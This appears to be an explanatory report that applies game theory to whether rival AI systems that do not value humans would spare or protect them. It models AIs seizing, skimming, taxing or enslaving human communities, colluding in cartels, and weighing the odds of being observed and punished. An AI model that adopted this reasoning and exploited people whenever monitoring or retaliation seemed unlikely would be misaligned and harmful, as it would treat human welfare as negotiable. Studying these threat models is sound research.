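# Can it pay competing AI agents to protect weaker parties?

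## What it means for kindness to the weak to pay

Instrumental benevolence means treating others well because doing so serves one's own goals, whatever those goals are. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term refers to the hope that very capable AI systems might spare humans, or even protect them, without caring about them at all, because other powerful agents would reward them for it or punish them for doing otherwise. This hope goes back at least to 2008. Testing it takes some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

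Suppose two rival AI systems, A and B, have roughly equal power, and a human community living between them runs solar farms and a chip factory. Each year, either system could take the community's output by force instead of paying for it. The community is a weaker party because it could not do enough in return to deter either system. Neither system values human lives; A's only goal, for example, might be to compute as many decimals of pi as it can. The community cannot give A a reason to pay, but B may be able to. B could respond to a seizure by ending its trade with A, attacking A, or warning other systems against dealing with A. If A expects to lose more from B's response than it would gain from the free chips, it will pay the humans and leave them in peace, even though it places no value on their lives.

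If A had spared the community because it valued the humans' welfare for its own sake, that would be final benevolence. An observer could not tell the two motives apart until the incentives changed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to compute pi. It may serve human welfare for as long as that is the best way to get more decimals, but once it expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The question here is whether sparing the community pays, not whether A *ought* to do it.

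### Why greater intelligence may not bring better goals

Instrumental kindness would be unnecessary if intelligence brought final kindness with it. Many people seem to assume that it does. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine pre-registered studies in which participants (3,895 in total) tended to infer from a machine's intelligence that it was also morally competent and motivated.

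If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, the inference is unsafe. Bostrom defines intelligence as instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and claims that more or less any level of it could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, could care only about calculating decimals of pi, making paperclips or counting the grains of sand on Boracay. David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire supports the thesis, because it implies that learning more never supplies a motive. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view, though. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

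The thesis concerns what is possible and leaves open which goals real systems will have. Bostrom allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. Leonard Dung goes somewhat further in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, where he expects a superintelligent system with goals bad for humanity usually to keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement. He also gives what he calls tentative reasons to think the thesis would hold for systems built with methods close to today's machine learning.

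If that is right, protection for weaker parties has to come from incentives rather than values, and the default incentives look bad. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and removing threats, and humans could be both a resource and a threat. But he says the argument applies most straightforwardly to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. For a superintelligence that may have peers, he writes, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understands. This reservation matters a great deal for A and B, because the hope that kindness would serve their own goals depends on it.

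### The dispute since 2008

Mark Waser's *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) proposed that ethics has a universal foundation towards which intelligent behaviour tends to converge. The AI researchers Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, read him as holding that friendly AI is essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. By their account, he drew his evidence from evolution and human history, and also argued more abstractly that cooperating is economically viable and refusing to cooperate is not. The reasoning seems to be that almost any goal is easier to reach with help than against interference, and a community can withhold help from members who damage it, so a clever enough agent avoids doing damage.

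However, evidence that useful partners cooperate with one another is not evidence that they spare those who have nothing to offer. A and B could cooperate fully with each other and still work together to rob the humans. Goertzel and Pitt contrast Waser's view with one they attribute to Hugo de Garis, that a vastly superior mind would almost certainly not care about benefiting humans, just as people usually don't care about benefiting less intelligent creatures. They accept neither extreme and look for ways to improve the odds of a good outcome. One of their nine proposals is to create a mutually supportive community of AIs.

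The most direct reply to the optimists came in 2010. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, separate three routes by which greater intelligence might lead to better treatment of humans:

1. The agent has direct instrumental reasons to treat humans well.
2. It acquires a lasting disposition to behave benevolently.
3. It comes to value human welfare intrinsically.

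They conclude that each route is insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI, unless its designers deliberately provide for it and the right preconditions hold.

Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Joshua Fox argued against the first route, the one at stake here. Fox argued that agents are instrumentally benevolent because others can monitor, punish and reward them, and humans may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. His example was how people treat horses. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a wiki entry whose first listed editor is Fox, similarly holds that benevolence is an instrumental value for an AI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. The entry also dismisses the hope that an agent that behaves well for gain might come to value good behavior for its own sake, as Kant thought people could. An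 agent that replaces its goals makes its present goals less likely to be achieved, so it has a reason not to replace them. Bostrom accepts that reason but lists exceptions, one of which bears on the second route. An agent that loses deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let others verify the change.

Cannon agreed with Fox's practical conclusion that engineers must build benevolence in, but he questioned Fox's example of horses. He thought the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggested that Fox was taking too narrow a view. A horse cannot punish a cruel owner, but in many places a court can, so the weaker party's own lack of power does not settle whether kindness to it pays. However, the court acts because enough people care about horses, so the protection still depends on final benevolence. Among AIs that care about no one, a third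 party would need some other reason to protect the weaker party.

The capacity to punish can also fade gradually. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of it. The lower such an AI's chance of winning, the weaker its motive to fight, and humans can weaken that motive further by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what the AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from successful aggression. Fox's threshold of "roughly equal power" is therefore better read as a gradual decline in the incentive to cooperate as the AI grows stronger. In all these arguments humans do the monitoring, which leaves open what happens when the monitors are other AIs.

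Alexey Turchin (2021) also takes the optimistic side in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he addressed to the AI itself. He calls imitating a benevolent AI a convergent subgoal, meaning that it would serve nearly any goal that requires the agent to survive. His case rests on how little the AI would have to give up. An AI that commanded a galaxy could provide humanity with the energy of about 100,000 stars by giving it one millionth of its resources, and he argues that this would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than one millionth.

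A simple model shows how low that bar is. Let the AI's success be its resources multiplied by its probability *p* of surviving to use them. Giving up a share *c* of the resources to raise the probability by *d* pays when

(1 − *c*)(*p* + *d*) > *p*, which is roughly *d* > *cp* for small *c*.

With *c* at one millionth and *p* at 0.9, a rise of about nine parts in ten million is enough.

Everything then depends on what causes the rise. Turchin offers around forty arguments, mostly in the style of Pascal's wager, where a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies a modest sacrifice. For instance, the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats humans, so it should act as though an unseen peer were always watching. He answers two objections. The first is that an AI might ignore all bets on remote possibilities. He replies that the chance of being in a simulation is not remote, and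 is probably above one half. The second is that the remote possibilities might cancel out, since killing the humans would be better in some of them. He replies that extermination is irreversible, so an AI that waits keeps both options.

The second answer gives A some reason not to exterminate people, but much less reason not to steal from them. A could take the solar farms, leave the people alive, and keep its options open. The figure of one millionth also applies to an AI that already owns a galaxy. Early on, when A and B are competing on a single planet, humans may hold a large part of everything worth having, so an AI would give up much more by leaving it alone. Turchin himself thinks that a young AI, already improving itself but not yet superintelligent, is the most dangerous kind, partly because its competitors put it under pressure. He estimates that publishing the message improves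 humanity's chances by on the order of one per cent.

This is still disputed. In a conversation with the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares, the economist Scott Sumner said that more intelligent agents tend to behave more ethically, and he was cautiously optimistic that this pattern would continue beyond human level. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* is a sceptical response. *Will artificial superintelligence kill us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts humanity's chance of survival at between ten and forty per cent. It bases its best hope on the instrumental version of the argument, the possibility that AIs with the wrong goals would still see a practical benefit in preserving humanity.

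### One table, several outcomes

"Cooperation pays" can mean several things, which a small table helps to distinguish. Each year, A and B separately decide whether to seize the community's output. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B refrains | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A seizes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither system seizes anything, both buy chips and do well. If only one seizes, it gets everything for free and the other gets nothing. If both seize, they fight and destroy most of what they were fighting over. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for what follows.

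Suppose A and B face this choice only once. If B refrains, A gets 5 by seizing and 3 by refraining. If B seizes, A gets 1 by seizing and 0 by refraining. A does better by seizing either way, and so does B. Both therefore seize and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and seizing in this game is what they call defection. Mutual seizure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

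Repeating the game changes the expected payoffs, because B can now respond to what A did last year. Let *w* be the continuation probability, the chance after each round that the two will meet again. Suppose both follow the rule "refrain until the other seizes, then always seize". A system that keeps to the rule expects a total of 3/(1 − *w*). One that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the rule is at least as good whenever *w* is one half or more. At *w* = 0.9, keeping it yields 30 and breaking it yields 14, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

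Both agents playing "always seize" is also an equilibrium at *w* = 0.9, and at every other value of *w*, because an agent facing a rival who always seizes gets 0 instead of 1 whenever it refrains. The previous result is therefore not enough to conclude that kindness pays.

Another equilibrium is worse for the humans, because the two AIs cooperate to rob them every year. A and B could take turns, A robbing the community in odd years and B in even years, and punish any breach with permanent mutual seizure. At *w* = 0.9, the system that goes first expects about 26 and the other about 24. Neither gains by breaking the deal, since that would leave it with at most about 12.

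With these payoffs, the AIs prefer restraint, which earns them 30 each, to taking turns seizing. If the payoff for seizing alone rises from 5 to 7, taking turns earns them about 37 and 33, so both prefer that to restraint. Textbooks usually exclude this case from the prisoner's dilemma by requiring that twice the payoff for mutual cooperation exceed the sum of the payoffs for seizing alone and for being the only one to hold back. Real situations need not meet that condition, and the AIs' payoffs don't include the community's welfare.

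Repeated games normally have many equilibria. The folk theorems show, roughly, that when players are likely enough to meet again, almost any division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player does better than under the worst punishment the others can impose. Proving that protecting the weak *can* be an equilibrium therefore establishes fairly little. To expect protection, we also need a reason why agents would reach that equilibrium rather than another, such as where they start, how they learn, or which strategies spread.

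### Four conditions

For an agent that cares nothing for the weaker party, restraint pays only if four things hold together:

- **Observation:** someone learns of the act.
- **Leverage:** whoever learns of it can reward or punish the agent.
- **Relevance:** they count the treatment of the weak as grounds for doing so.
- **Price:** the expected loss exceeds the gain from exploitation.

The fourth depends on the first three. Restraint is the better choice when *o* × *r* × *L* > *g*, where *o* is the chance that an agent with leverage learns of the act, *r* is the chance that it treats the act as grounds for a response and carries the response out, *L* is the loss it would then inflict, and *g* is the gain from exploitation. In the original table, A gains 2 in the current year by seizing, and at *w* = 0.9 it loses 18 over the following years if restraint collapses. Restraint is therefore better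 for A only if the product of *o* and *r* exceeds one ninth. If there is an even chance that someone learns of the seizure and a one-in-five chance that they act on it, the product is one tenth, so A seizes even though the possible loss is nine times the gain.

These probabilities are A's own estimates, so Turchin's message, which is meant to raise the AI's estimate of *o*, could in principle work even if nobody is watching. Fox's argument about monitoring, punishment and reward concerns observation and leverage. Relevance gets less attention, perhaps because it is automatic when the victim is also the punisher. In the table, B retaliates because A's seizure left B with nothing. If A had robbed a community with which B never traded, B would have lost nothing and would need another reason to respond.

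This report applies the same four conditions to seven cases, each with its own answer to that problem. In two, the weaker party has only its own leverage, either as a partner in repeated dealings or as a source of useful work. In four others, third parties supply the incentive. They help only those with a good reputation (indirect reciprocity), may arrive later as stronger agents, join alliances, or treat kindness as a costly signal of what an agent is like. The seventh case is a set of experiments in which language-model agents play such games.

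## Direct dealings between unequals: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Without B in the example, A and the human community have only each other to deal with. Nobody else will respond if A mistreats the humans, but the humans can still help A after it has helped them and refuse after it has not. Cooperation that rests on such responses is called direct reciprocity. Between equals, it can last if the two are likely enough to meet again. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens when one side has much more to give than the other.

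In each round of the basic model, two players decide at the same time whether to help each other. A player who helps loses *c*. The strong player's help is worth (1 + α)*b* to the weak player, and the weak player's help is worth (1 − α)*b* to the strong one, where α runs from 0 up to 1 and measures how unequal their power is. After each round, the two meet again with probability *w*. For A and the community, the strong player's help might be flood defences and the weak player's help a batch of chips.

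Each player follows one of two strategies. A tit-for-tat player helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. An always-defect player never helps. Colnaghi and colleagues consider only these two because, if players make no mistakes, no other cooperative strategy can displace always-defect under conditions where tit-for-tat cannot.

### When the strong player keeps helping

Suppose the community plays tit-for-tat. If A does the same, it receives (1 − α)*b* and pays *c* in every round, for an expected total of ((1 − α)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). If A always defects, it receives (1 − α)*b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better for A when

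((1 − α)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > (1 − α)*b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/((1 − α)*b*).

Colnaghi and colleagues report this same threshold. The same steps for the weak player give *c*/((1 + α)*b*), which is lower whenever power is unequal. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and α = 0.5, the weak player is willing to cooperate once *w* exceeds 2/9, but the strong player only once it exceeds 2/3. As the power gap widens, the weak player's threshold falls and the strong player's rises, so the strong player's threshold decides whether cooperation lasts.

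| α | Value of the weak player's help | Strong player's net gain per round | *w* must exceed | Strong player's future loss if cooperation ends, at *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 5/6 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | out of reach | 0 |

At α = 2/3, the strong player gains exactly as much from the weak player's help as it gives up to keep receiving it, so no probability of meeting again is high enough to sustain cooperation. Beyond that point, the strong player loses by cooperating.

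Two of the four conditions hold automatically here. The victim knows what happened (observation) and has its own reason to respond (relevance). That leaves leverage and price. The strong player gains 1 by defecting, which is the payoff it would give up by helping, and the last column shows what it stands to lose. At *w* = 0.9, the loss drops below the gain once α passes about 0.63. Above that value, the low-power player is a weaker party in the full sense, because nothing it can do alone will change what A does.

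Above the threshold, cooperation is stable once established, but it may never start. Universal defection is also stable, whatever α and *w* are, so a population in which everyone defects stays that way. At *w* = 0.9 and α = 0, a player gains from trying tit-for-tat if at least about 6% of its potential partners also play it. The equations of Colnaghi and colleagues imply that a strong player needs about 22% at α = 0.5 and 56% at α = 0.6.

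The model also favors the weak by assuming that they can withhold everything they produce. If, after relations break down, A can still take by force a fraction *f* of what the community would have given, the threshold rises to *c*/((1 − *f*)(1 − α)*b*). At α = 0.5, with the same *b* and *c*, A's cooperation can't be sustained if A can take a third of the chips.

### Treating the weak differently

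Players in the basic model cannot choose one strategy for equals and another for weaker partners. Colnaghi and colleagues therefore built a second version in which a player meets an equal half the time, a stronger partner a quarter of the time and a weaker one a quarter of the time. The player can choose tit-for-tat or always-defect separately for each kind of meeting, which makes eight strategies.

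In the prisoner's dilemma, the opportunist strategy, which cooperates with equals and the strong but exploits the weak, is not stable. When two opportunists of unequal power meet, the weaker one cooperates in the first round and gets nothing back, so it would do better to defect too. Cooperating only with equals can be stable, but in simulations of finite populations it beat the alternatives only in large populations and over a narrow range of *w*. Otherwise the population mostly cooperated with everyone or with no one, depending on how likely partners were to meet again. Where repetition was frequent enough to support cooperation, agents usually cooperated with the weak too.

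The snowdrift game is less favorable to the weak player. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and both can go home if at least one of them digs. Digging costs 2*c* in total, which they can split or leave to one person. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and α = 0.5, a weak driver who digs alone gets 2.5, compared with 0 if nobody digs. The strong driver gets 0.5 by sharing the work and 1.5 by leaving it to the weak driver. Full cooperation has the same threshold as before, but the opportunist now does best when *w* is low to moderate. The weak player can be exploited because it needs the road cleared. A community that badly needs a flood barrier might be in the same position if A also benefits from the barrier and knows that the community will build it anyway.

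In both games the average rate of cooperation fell as α rose, and it fell more steeply when *w* was high. Results from experiments with people are mostly similar. In the studies that Colnaghi and colleagues review, people cooperated less in asymmetric prisoner's dilemmas than in symmetric ones, and the temptation to defect was stronger for those with less to gain from cooperating. In one study, the players who gained more from cooperation, the equivalent of the weak side here, were less likely to retaliate after a defection. This is risky for them, because tit-for-tat protects only those who retaliate. The evidence is mixed for other kinds of power. When players differed in how effectively they could punish, cooperation rose in a game with variable contributions but not in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

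### If the strong may become weak

Everyone in the second version is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, but this gives the strong very little reason for restraint. Positions appear to change between relationships, so the partner a player meets when weak is not the one it exploited when strong, and that partner responds only to how it is treated itself. A player can therefore defect whenever it is strong and lose nothing in its other relationships, so the threshold for cooperating with the weak stays at *c*/((1 − α)*b*). If players had to use one strategy with everybody, the threshold would fall to *c*/*b*, because what they gained when weak would offset what they gave up when strong.

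Reversals of strength within a single relationship would matter much more. Suppose A expects the community to be the stronger side in a fraction *q* of their future rounds. The threshold for *w* becomes *c*/((1 − α + 2α*q*)*b*). At α = 0.9, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 again, A has no reason to cooperate if positions are fixed, but if *q* is one fifth, A has reason to cooperate once *w* exceeds about 0.72.

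This probably doesn't help humans much when they face a superintelligence. In the same example, A would have to expect humans to be the stronger party in at least 13% of future rounds. If A expects to stay ahead of humans and worries only about being overtaken by another AI, humans are no more able to reciprocate than before.

### A simulation in which power helped

An agent-based simulation in Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Imaginary states on a grid dealt repeatedly with their neighbours. They gained or lost energy according to their payoffs, copied themselves when they had enough, and died when they ran out or grew too old. They played five games: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (another name for the snowdrift game), stag hunt, assurance and deadlock. In stag hunt and assurance,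 mutual cooperation is the best outcome for both sides. In deadlock, both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Majeski then tested whether ten cooperative states could take over a world with fifty unconditional defectors. Some of the cooperators received one of two kinds of power. The first added one point to every payoff. The second let a state refuse to deal with a less powerful neighbour that had defected in three of their last six meetings.

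Power helped cooperators most when they never retaliated. Across the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt, these unconditional cooperators took over in 20% of runs without power and 68% with it. The right to refuse was the more effective kind of power. They took over in 87% of runs with it, compared with 50% with the bonus. In the prisoner's dilemma, they never took over without power. With the right to refuse, they took over in seven of ten runs, although cooperation later collapsed at least once in five of those seven. In deadlock, neither kind of power helped.

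These results are compatible with those of Colnaghi and colleagues because the two studies address different questions. Majeski gave power only to states that were already cooperating, and measured whether they survived and spread. The bonus leaves the incentive to defect unchanged because it raises the payoffs for defecting and cooperating equally. The right to refuse is a form of partner choice, which Colnaghi and colleagues leave out. So the simulation gives some reason to think that a powerful agent that already cooperates can help cooperation spread. But the threshold still applies to a powerful agent that cares nothing for the weak and is deciding whether to help them.

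### What helping costs the strong

Colnaghi and colleagues assume that helping costs both sides the same. This may understate the optimists' case, since Turchin argued that sparing humanity would cost a vast AI almost nothing. The *c* in the threshold is the strong player's own cost, so if helping cost A only 0.1, A would keep cooperating whenever *w* exceeded one third, even at α = 0.9.

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can matter. The experimenters paired people online for at least 20 rounds. Each player received a fixed number of tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by the contributor's productivity and split the pot equally. A player with a productivity of 1.6 therefore gets back 0.8 for every token contributed, losing 0.2, while the partner gains 0.8. Full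 cooperation can be an equilibrium only if, for each player, *w* times the benefit from the partner's contributions is at least as large as the player's own net loss from contributing. The table gives the lowest *w* that meets this condition, next to the players' average contributions in the experiment.

| Tokens per round | Productivity | Lowest *w* for full cooperation | Average share contributed |
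|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | out of reach | 45.5% |

Unequal wealth reduces cooperation in the second row but not in the fourth, where the richer player is also the more productive. That player gets back 0.95 of every token it contributes, so full cooperation costs it 3.75 tokens a round and brings in 16.25 from the partner. In the last row the richer player is the less productive one, and full cooperation would cost it more than it receives. People in that position still contributed about 40% of their tokens. Human subjects are often more generous than this calculation requires, but an AI without concern for others may not be.

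Hauser and colleagues prove that, even when helping takes little from the helper, full cooperation is impossible once one player holds nearly everything, because the others then have too little to withhold. With productivities of 1.6, this happens when one side owns more than 80% of the tokens.

This limit can move a long way when players lose little by contributing. In a follow-up, *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) looked for the division of wealth that keeps full cooperation stable at the lowest continuation probability, *w*. In one three-player example, one player is so productive that it recovers nearly all of what it contributes. The best division gives that player almost all the wealth, and full cooperation is then stable at a *w* of 0.005. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang,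 Hilbe and Zhang (2026) found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow in proportion to contributions, but lowers it when returns depend on reaching a threshold.

A group's total can be high even when its weakest members keep little of their own. In another three-player example, Hübner and colleagues simulated players who learned by trial and error. The group did best when its least productive member had no tokens. That member still received a third of the pot, but only because the game's rules guaranteed it, and nothing obliges A to share with the community in this way.

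By leaving the humans in peace, A gives up whatever it could have gained from their land and sunlight. That loss probably grows as A gets better at using them, while the value of human-made chips falls as A gets better at making its own. Both changes raise the threshold. Once the chips are worth less to A than what it gives up to get them, the humans cannot protect themselves by answering in kind, however long the relationship lasts. They would need to offer something else that A wants and cannot take, such as work they can withhold, or they would need B to be involved again, with its own reason to respond.

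## Rival superintelligences that profit from human work

Work is harder to steal than goods. An AI can carry off a warehouse of chips, but next year's chips don't exist until people make them, and people who expect to lose everything have little reason to work. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses this to argue that catastrophe is less likely than most writers on AI risk suppose. His AI gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. He puts it in four situations, removing one of the humans' protections each time.

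### Humans can punish the AI

In the first situation, the AI is weak enough for a government to discipline. It moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. After a theft, humans can do nothing, or they can take the zinc back and impose a sanction, such as a fine or a cap on the AI's electricity and computing power. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is sanctioned. Humans do best when it trades. After a theft, they lose *H* if they do nothing and *C*, the cost of enforcement, if they respond.

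The AI predicts whether humans will punish a theft. If enforcement costs them less than they would lose to the theft (*C* < *H*), they will, so the AI trades and both sides gain. If *C* is greater than *H*, the AI steals. For example, when enforcement costs 6, humans will punish a theft that loses them 10 but not one that loses them 5. The game is played only once, so they have no reason to punish a small theft at a loss to deter the next one. Thompson accepts that such thefts go unpunished and compares this with how societies tolerate some crime.

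### Humans can move to a rival

In the other three situations, the AI is too strong for sanctions to work. In the second, several equally strong AIs control separate territories, and none can take anything from another. The game now repeats. Each period, the local AI can trade, steal, or skim, which means taking little enough that people would rather stay. Humans can do nothing, attempt a useless sanction, or flee, which moves part of their productive capacity to a rival's territory. Thompson assumes that they flee permanently after the first theft.

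Let *S* be what the AI gets in a period when it steals, *T* what it gets when it skims, and *s* what it gets in each period after people have fled, with *S* > *T* > *s*. It never trades, because Thompson assumes that even *s* is worth more to the AI than buying zinc at the market price. Its patience is δ, the value to it now of one unit received next period. This plays the same part as the probability of meeting again in direct reciprocity. Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing at once and living on what remains is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims when

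δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If the AI is patient enough, humans lose a modest amount to skimming every period. Otherwise, they lose everything once. After that, they lose more to the rival than they would have lost to skimming, but less than they would lose by staying with the first AI.

B only has to want what the refugees can produce. It doesn't have to disapprove of what A did, or even know about it. This is a simpler answer to the problem of relevance than any that requires B to care how A treats people. But B must also take less than A would, and Thompson assumes this rather than deriving it. He suggests that a rival might need less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. The people might also be able to move on again, in which case B would face the same calculation as A.

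How well the threat works also depends on what people can take with them. In the original example, the solar farms and the chip factory would stay behind with A. Suppose stealing brings A 100 once, while skimming brings it 40 each period. If A gets 10 each period after people leave, it skims when δ is at least 0.67. If the abandoned plant still brings it 30 each period, δ has to be at least 0.86.

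### One AI rules everyone

In a third situation, people cannot flee because they are physically trapped, the AIs collude, or one AI is far stronger than its rivals. Humans then have no moves. The AI can trade, steal or tax, and a tax leaves people enough to keep producing. The condition for restraint is the same as before, but here *s* is low because people who have lost everything make less zinc afterwards. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that an autocrat with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its output.

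Suppose, for illustration, that people produce 100(1 − *t*) when they expect the AI to take a share *t*. The AI then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is greatest at *t* = 1/2, when people produce 50 and the AI takes 25. Now suppose people have produced 100 because they expected to keep it all. If the AI seizes the 100, they never produce anything for it again. Collecting 25 in tax every period instead is worth 25/(1 − δ), where δ is the value to the AI of each period relative to the one before. This is at least 100 only if δ is 0.75 or more, so the AI seizes everything if δ is lower. Once people have adjusted to the tax, there is only 50 to seize, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

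Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this kind of test easily, because a digital mind can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived AI may lose its territory. If its δ would otherwise be 0.95 but it sees a one-in-four chance each period that a rival will drive it out, its effective δ is about 0.71, which is too low to stop it from seizing the 100.

Even when the AI is patient, people keep only a quarter of what they would have had without it. They do worse still if they cannot afford to stop working. If output falls more slowly, as 100(1 − *t*)^(1/4), the AI does best by taking 80%, which gives it about 53 and leaves them about 13. Thompson thinks a ruler might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if promising to do so led people to produce enough extra.

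He applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as they raised output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. The weakest people would benefit least, because the AI would have no direct reason to look after those who cannot work. Their best protection might be that their suffering would make their relatives work less.

### The AI must pay in advance

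In the last situation, an all-powerful AI gets only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have a tenuous claim to the same people. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first, and can produce either a large surplus for trade or only enough to live on. The AI can then steal from them, trade with them or ignore them.

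If humans have produced a surplus, the AI steals it. If they have produced only enough to live on, stealing brings in so little that the AI would rather use its time elsewhere. It can still get zinc by paying now for delivery later. Humans deliver, because otherwise the AI will take what little they have. Let *E* be the value of the zinc to the AI, *I* what it gets by ignoring humans, and β the factor by which it discounts the delay. The AI pays in advance when β ≥ *I*/*E*, and humans then receive the full gains from trade. If β is lower, the AI leaves them alone at subsistence level. For example, if ignoring humans is worth 24 and the zinc is worth 30, the AI pays in advance only if β is at least 0.8.

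The AI in the bleakest case still needs some patience. In the introduction, Thompson describes it as having "no long-term stake", but also says that the threat to stop producing forces a *patient* AI to pay. These are compatible, since an AI can care about next year without expecting to control these particular people by then. Thompson adds that the worst outcome requires an AI that is short-sighted, immune to sanctions and impossible to escape. In the final model, though, even a short-sighted AI doesn't rob people who have made no surplus, because it gains more by doing something else.

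The claim that humans fare worse in each successive situation doesn't quite fit the models either. If the AI is patient in the last model, humans get their best possible payoff, which they never get under skimming or taxation. This is partly because Thompson changes the assumptions. In the second and third models, robbing people who have fled or become discouraged is still more profitable for the AI than trade. In the fourth, robbing people at subsistence is the AI's worst option, and humans can choose subsistence before the AI acts.

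The model omits two things a strong AI might do. It could take back its payment, unless people had already used it up or hidden it. It could also force people to produce by threatening something worse than poverty. The AI can't seize zinc that nobody has refined, but the ore is already in the ground, so withholding work protects people only if the AI needs them to mine it.

### Is human work worth the land it uses?

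Suppose the AI could clear people off their land and use the land and energy for itself, with a return of *r* per period. In the tax example, people are worth at most 25 per period to it. If *r* is more than 25, the AI gains more by removing them, however patient it is.

The patience that keeps the AI from robbing its workers can also leave them worse off, because it makes the AI more willing to invest in replacing them. If the AI has to spend 500 once to clear the land and build machines, replacement is profitable when *r* − 25 is greater than 500(1 − δ). This requires *r* to exceed 75 at δ = 0.9, but only 30 at δ = 0.99.

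Thompson's reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose one of the AI's processors can spend an hour either refining 10 kilograms of zinc or doing design work worth 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can refine 1 kilogram in an hour. The AI is ten times better at refining, but it loses the equivalent of 90 kilograms for every hour its processor spends on zinc instead of design. It would rather leave refining to people and collect part of what they make.

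That is a good reason to use people who are already there, but it doesn't show that the AI should keep them there, because it assumes a fixed number of people and processors. If the land and power that support one person could run one more processor, the AI would be comparing 1 kilogram an hour with 100. Comparative advantage means that human work has some value, but not necessarily enough to cover a human's food, land and energy. In a human economy, the law usually stops a more productive firm from seizing a less productive worker's home, but nobody can enforce such a law in Thompson's last three situations.

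Turchin's argument that sparing humanity would take only a tiny fraction of a vast AI's wealth doesn't answer this objection by itself. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to take even a tiny gain, unless sparing people brings it something larger. Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans and harms them only as a side effect, and suggests that humans could bribe it to stop. But this faces the same difficulty, because humans would need to offer something that the AI wanted and couldn't just take.

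### Would the rivals collude?

Competition between AIs can benefit people a lot while it lasts. In the tax example, suppose people can move freely between A and B. If A takes half, B can offer to take 40%, attract everyone and collect 24. A can then offer 30%, and so on. The undercutting stops when hosting people brings in no more than *r*, because an AI could then do just as well by using the land itself. The table shows how people fare under this competition, compared with a cartel in which both AIs agree to take half.

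| Return on the land without people (*r*) | Share taken under competition | People keep under competition | People keep under a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 25 |
| 9 | 10% | 81 | 25 |
| 21 | 30% | 49 | 25 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| More than 25 | No AI hosts people | 0 | 0 |

The AIs have a motive to stop undercutting each other. With *r* at zero, two AIs that agree to take half and divide the people equally collect 12.5 each per period. If one slightly undercuts the other, it gets nearly 25 once, and then competition drives its income to zero. The cartel therefore holds if δ is at least 0.5. With *n* AIs, the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.75 for four AIs and 0.9 for ten. In this example, an AI that is just patient enough not to seize everything when it rules alone is also patient enough to sustain a cartel of four.

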